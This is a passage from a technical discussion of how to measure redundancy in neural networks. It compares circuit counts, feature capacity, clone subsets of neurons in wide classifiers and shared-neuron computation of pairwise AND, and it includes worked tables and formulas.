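This comparison is fairer than the one between widths. Each gate's circuits run from the two inputs to that gate's own output, so there are 18 candidate edges however many gates the network computes. The fall in circuit counts must therefore come from the trained weights or from the rule for skipping dense circuits. If the researchers measured density against the whole network, adding outputs loosened the rule, which would have raised the counts.

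The fall still doesn't show that the networks lost alternative mechanisms. A network that computes only one gate may have many edges that make little difference, so a circuit for that gate works with or without them. Once the network uses those edges to compute other gates, their weights are larger, and adding them to the circuit may spoil its output. The number of circuits padded with unnecessary edges would then fall even if the number of minimal circuits stayed the same.

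The experiments suggest that redundancy depends more on a network's spare capacity than on its size. Extrapolating from wide networks trained on one gate to large language models is therefore risky, because developers train larger models on more data and expect them to perform more tasks. A model with ten times as many neurons might have no more spare neurons for any one task.

### Counts that allow for width

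A fair comparison between networks of different sizes needs a circuit count that doesn't rise when someone adds neurons that do nothing. We can test counts on a network that copies one input bit to its output through two hidden layers of k neurons each, where a neuron switches on if it receives any signal. In one version, only a single path from input to output has nonzero weights. In the other, every edge carries the signal, so any complete path is enough to copy the bit.

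| What the experimenter counts | One path, k = 2 | One path, k = 5 | All paths, k = 2 | All paths, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working circuits | 32 | 4.3 billion | 95 | 30 billion |
| Share of edge subsets that work | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37% | 88% |
| Minimal circuits | 1 | 1 | 4 | 25 |
| Most circuits with no edge in common | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The number of working circuits grows by a factor of more than 100 million in both versions, so we can't use it to tell useful copies from unused neurons. The other three counts stay constant in the first version and rise in the second.

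The number of disjoint circuits is closer to what an engineer would call redundancy than the number of minimal circuits is. With five disjoint paths, at least five edges have to fail before the network fails. The 25 minimal circuits are combinations of far fewer parts, because each edge from the input or to the output belongs to five of them.

The share of subsets that work is the chance that the network still works if a coin toss decides whether to delete each edge. An experimenter can estimate it by sampling, even when the minimal circuits are impractical to count. But the test deletes about half the edges on average, so a network that could lose any fifth of them but never half would score close to zero. It would therefore be worth repeating the test with smaller chances of deletion.

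Even a good count of circuits needs a baseline, because Méloux and colleagues found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. Repeating the count in such networks at each width would show how much of the increase is due to training. Casper and colleagues used a similar baseline for surplus neurons.

### What the capacity measure leaves out

"Capacity" has no single meaning, which complicates any attempt to measure redundancy as the capacity a network doesn't need. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), distinguishes seven quantities that researchers call capacity, including the number of features per dimension, the number of messages a layer can keep apart and the number of functions it can compute.

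The measure that comes closest to the issue of duplication is the capacity of a single feature. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

Here W_i is the direction of feature i, a list of how strongly the feature drives each neuron. The dot product W_i · W_j multiplies the corresponding entries of two directions and adds up the results. The sum runs over all features, including i. C_i is 1 if the feature's direction is at right angles to every other, and it falls as other features overlap with it. The capacities of a layer's features add up to at most the number of neurons. For example, three features at 120 degrees to one another in a layer of two neurons each have a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, for a total of 2.

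Now compare a feature that one neuron holds, with direction (1, 0), and a feature spread equally over two, with direction (1, 1)/√2. Both directions have length 1, so W_i · W_i is 1. If all other features are orthogonal to them, the rest of the sum is zero and both features score

C_i = 1² / 1² = 1

The measure therefore can't detect that a second neuron also carries the feature. Scherlis and colleagues note that rotating all the directions together leaves capacity unchanged, and a 45-degree rotation turns the first arrangement into the second. That rotation changes how many neurons carry the feature, so a measure that ignores rotation can't detect duplication.

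A feature spread over two neurons isn't always redundant, either. If it is the only feature in the layer, the neurons are duplicates, and either can replace both once its outgoing weight is doubled. If a second feature has direction (1, −1)/√2, one neuron carries the sum of the two features and the other carries their difference. Removing either neuron makes it impossible to tell the features apart. The first feature has a capacity of 1 in both cases.

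Capacity also stops rising at the width where duplication could begin. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues analyse, N equally important and sufficiently sparse features each get a capacity of D/N in a layer of D neurons, up to a maximum of 1. Six features get ½ each with three neurons and 1 each with six. With twelve neurons they still get 1 each, whether the extra six neurons are copies or do nothing, so capacity can show that a layer is crowded but not whether it contains duplicates.

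### Interchangeable groups in wide layers

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found evidence that some wide layers use their extra neurons for copies. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, set the others to zero and measured the error without retraining. Above a critical size, the subset's test error was about the same as that of a complete network with a last hidden layer of that size.

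The critical size was about 50 of 512 neurons for telling odd from even handwritten digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10, and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes instead of ten. Subsets above these sizes still classified almost all the training images correctly and could reconstruct the whole layer's activations almost perfectly, with errors that looked like independent noise. Doimo and colleagues call such a subset a clone. Dividing each layer's width by its critical size gives about ten clones in the first network and five in each of the others.

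This is good evidence of redundancy in the last layer. Removing one neuron should hardly matter, and removing half of them at random lowers accuracy only somewhat. But each clone is a group of 50 to 200 neurons, and no two neurons need to be alike. The clones also have no fixed membership, since nearly any large enough subset will do. They all depend on the same earlier layers, so they aren't disjoint circuits for the whole task, and damage to an earlier layer could affect every clone at once.

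Wide networks developed clones only when trained with weight decay until they made no errors on the training images. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, had no clones even with 8,192 neurons in its last layer, four times the usual number. It still got about 8% of the training images wrong. As with the logic gates, a network's spare capacity depends on how demanding the task is.

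Later work found that the same kind of network can have plenty to spare for easier tasks. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took networks trained on ImageNet, kept random neurons from the last hidden layer and trained a new linear classifier on them for each of several other tasks. They measure redundancy as a share:

redundancy = 1 − (neurons needed for a set fraction of full performance) / (neurons in the layer)

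With the fraction set at 90%, a standard ResNet50 with 2,048 neurons in its last layer had a redundancy score of 0.90 on CIFAR-10 but 0.20 on a task with 102 kinds of flower. Redundancy fell when the researchers retrained the network with narrower last layers, and a version with only eight neurons in that layer needed about 90% of them.

Measuring redundancy as the share of neurons that can be spared doesn't completely remove the effect of width. If a task needs a fixed number of neurons, that share rises as the layer gets wider. The CIFAR-10 scores imply that roughly 100 to 200 neurons were enough in each of six networks, whose last layers had 384 to 4,096 neurons. The wider layers do have more spare neurons, but this doesn't mean they encode the task differently. For the flower task, the number needed varied much more, from about 190 to 1,640. These tests also measure what a new classifier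 can extract from the neurons, which may differ from what the original network uses.

In language models, the answer again depends on whether one counts spare dimensions or their share. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) estimates in how many independent directions the vectors that Pythia models assign to words and word fragments vary. In every model from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, about 98% of the dimensions were in excess of this number. At a constant share, a model whose vectors have five times as many dimensions also has five times as many excess dimensions. The vectors may lie on a curved surface that bends through many more dimensions than it has itself, so one couldn't necessarily delete 98% of the dimensions.

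### When many computations share each neuron

Extra neurons can also improve a network without adding copies of anything. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition in language models is so strong that all the features overlap. In their toy model, the typical squared overlap between two features is inversely proportional to the width, so doubling the width halves both the interference and the resulting error. Four families of language models fit this pattern. In Doimo's classifiers, by contrast, the error above its limiting value is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, as it would be if the network were averaging independent copies. A wider network can therefore perform better because its features interfere less or because it averages more copies, so improved accuracy alone is not evidence of redundant circuits.

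*Compressed Computation*, the study of pairwise AND mentioned earlier, shows how sharing neurons between computations changes the effect of removing one. Its main network has 100 inputs, three of which are on at any time, and has to output the AND of each of the 4,950 pairs. It has only 1,000 hidden neurons, too few for each pair to have its own. Each neuron is connected to every input by one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in a seemingly random pattern.

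For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four classes. The table gives each class's activation when no other input is on, assuming a bias of 0.05.

| Class of neuron | Neither input on | Only the first on | Only the second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1: only the first weight positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: only the second weight positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
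| C: both weights negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four times (A + C − B1 − B2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND. Other inputs add noise to each neuron, but the output averages over all the neurons in a class, so most of the noise cancels. In the paper's approximate analysis, the variance of the remaining noise is proportional to s²/d, where s is the number of inputs that are on and d is the number of neurons.

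About three-quarters of the weights are positive, so class A has roughly 560 of the 1,000 neurons. Removing one of them lowers the output for two active inputs from 1 to about 0.998, if we ignore the noise. It also slightly disturbs the other 4,949 outputs. If each pair had its own neuron, removing one would destroy one output and leave the rest intact. A test that removes single neurons would therefore find no important neurons in the shared network. It would give the same result for a network with perfect backups, even though no neuron in the shared network is a backup for another.

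Training didn't produce separate circuits even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each pair its own, so a shortage of neurons isn't the only reason that pairs share them. The extra neurons were averaged in with the others, which reduced the noise. A wider network of this kind is less sensitive to the loss of any one neuron, but it contains no more separate mechanisms than a narrow one.

The measured overlap between circuits also depends on whether we count neurons or edges. The circuits for two pairs with no input in common share all the hidden neurons but no edges, since each has its own edges from the inputs and to the output. They therefore look completely independent when measured by edges, even though deleting neurons to disable one will damage the other. Removing a single AND from this network would require changing the weights that lead to its output.
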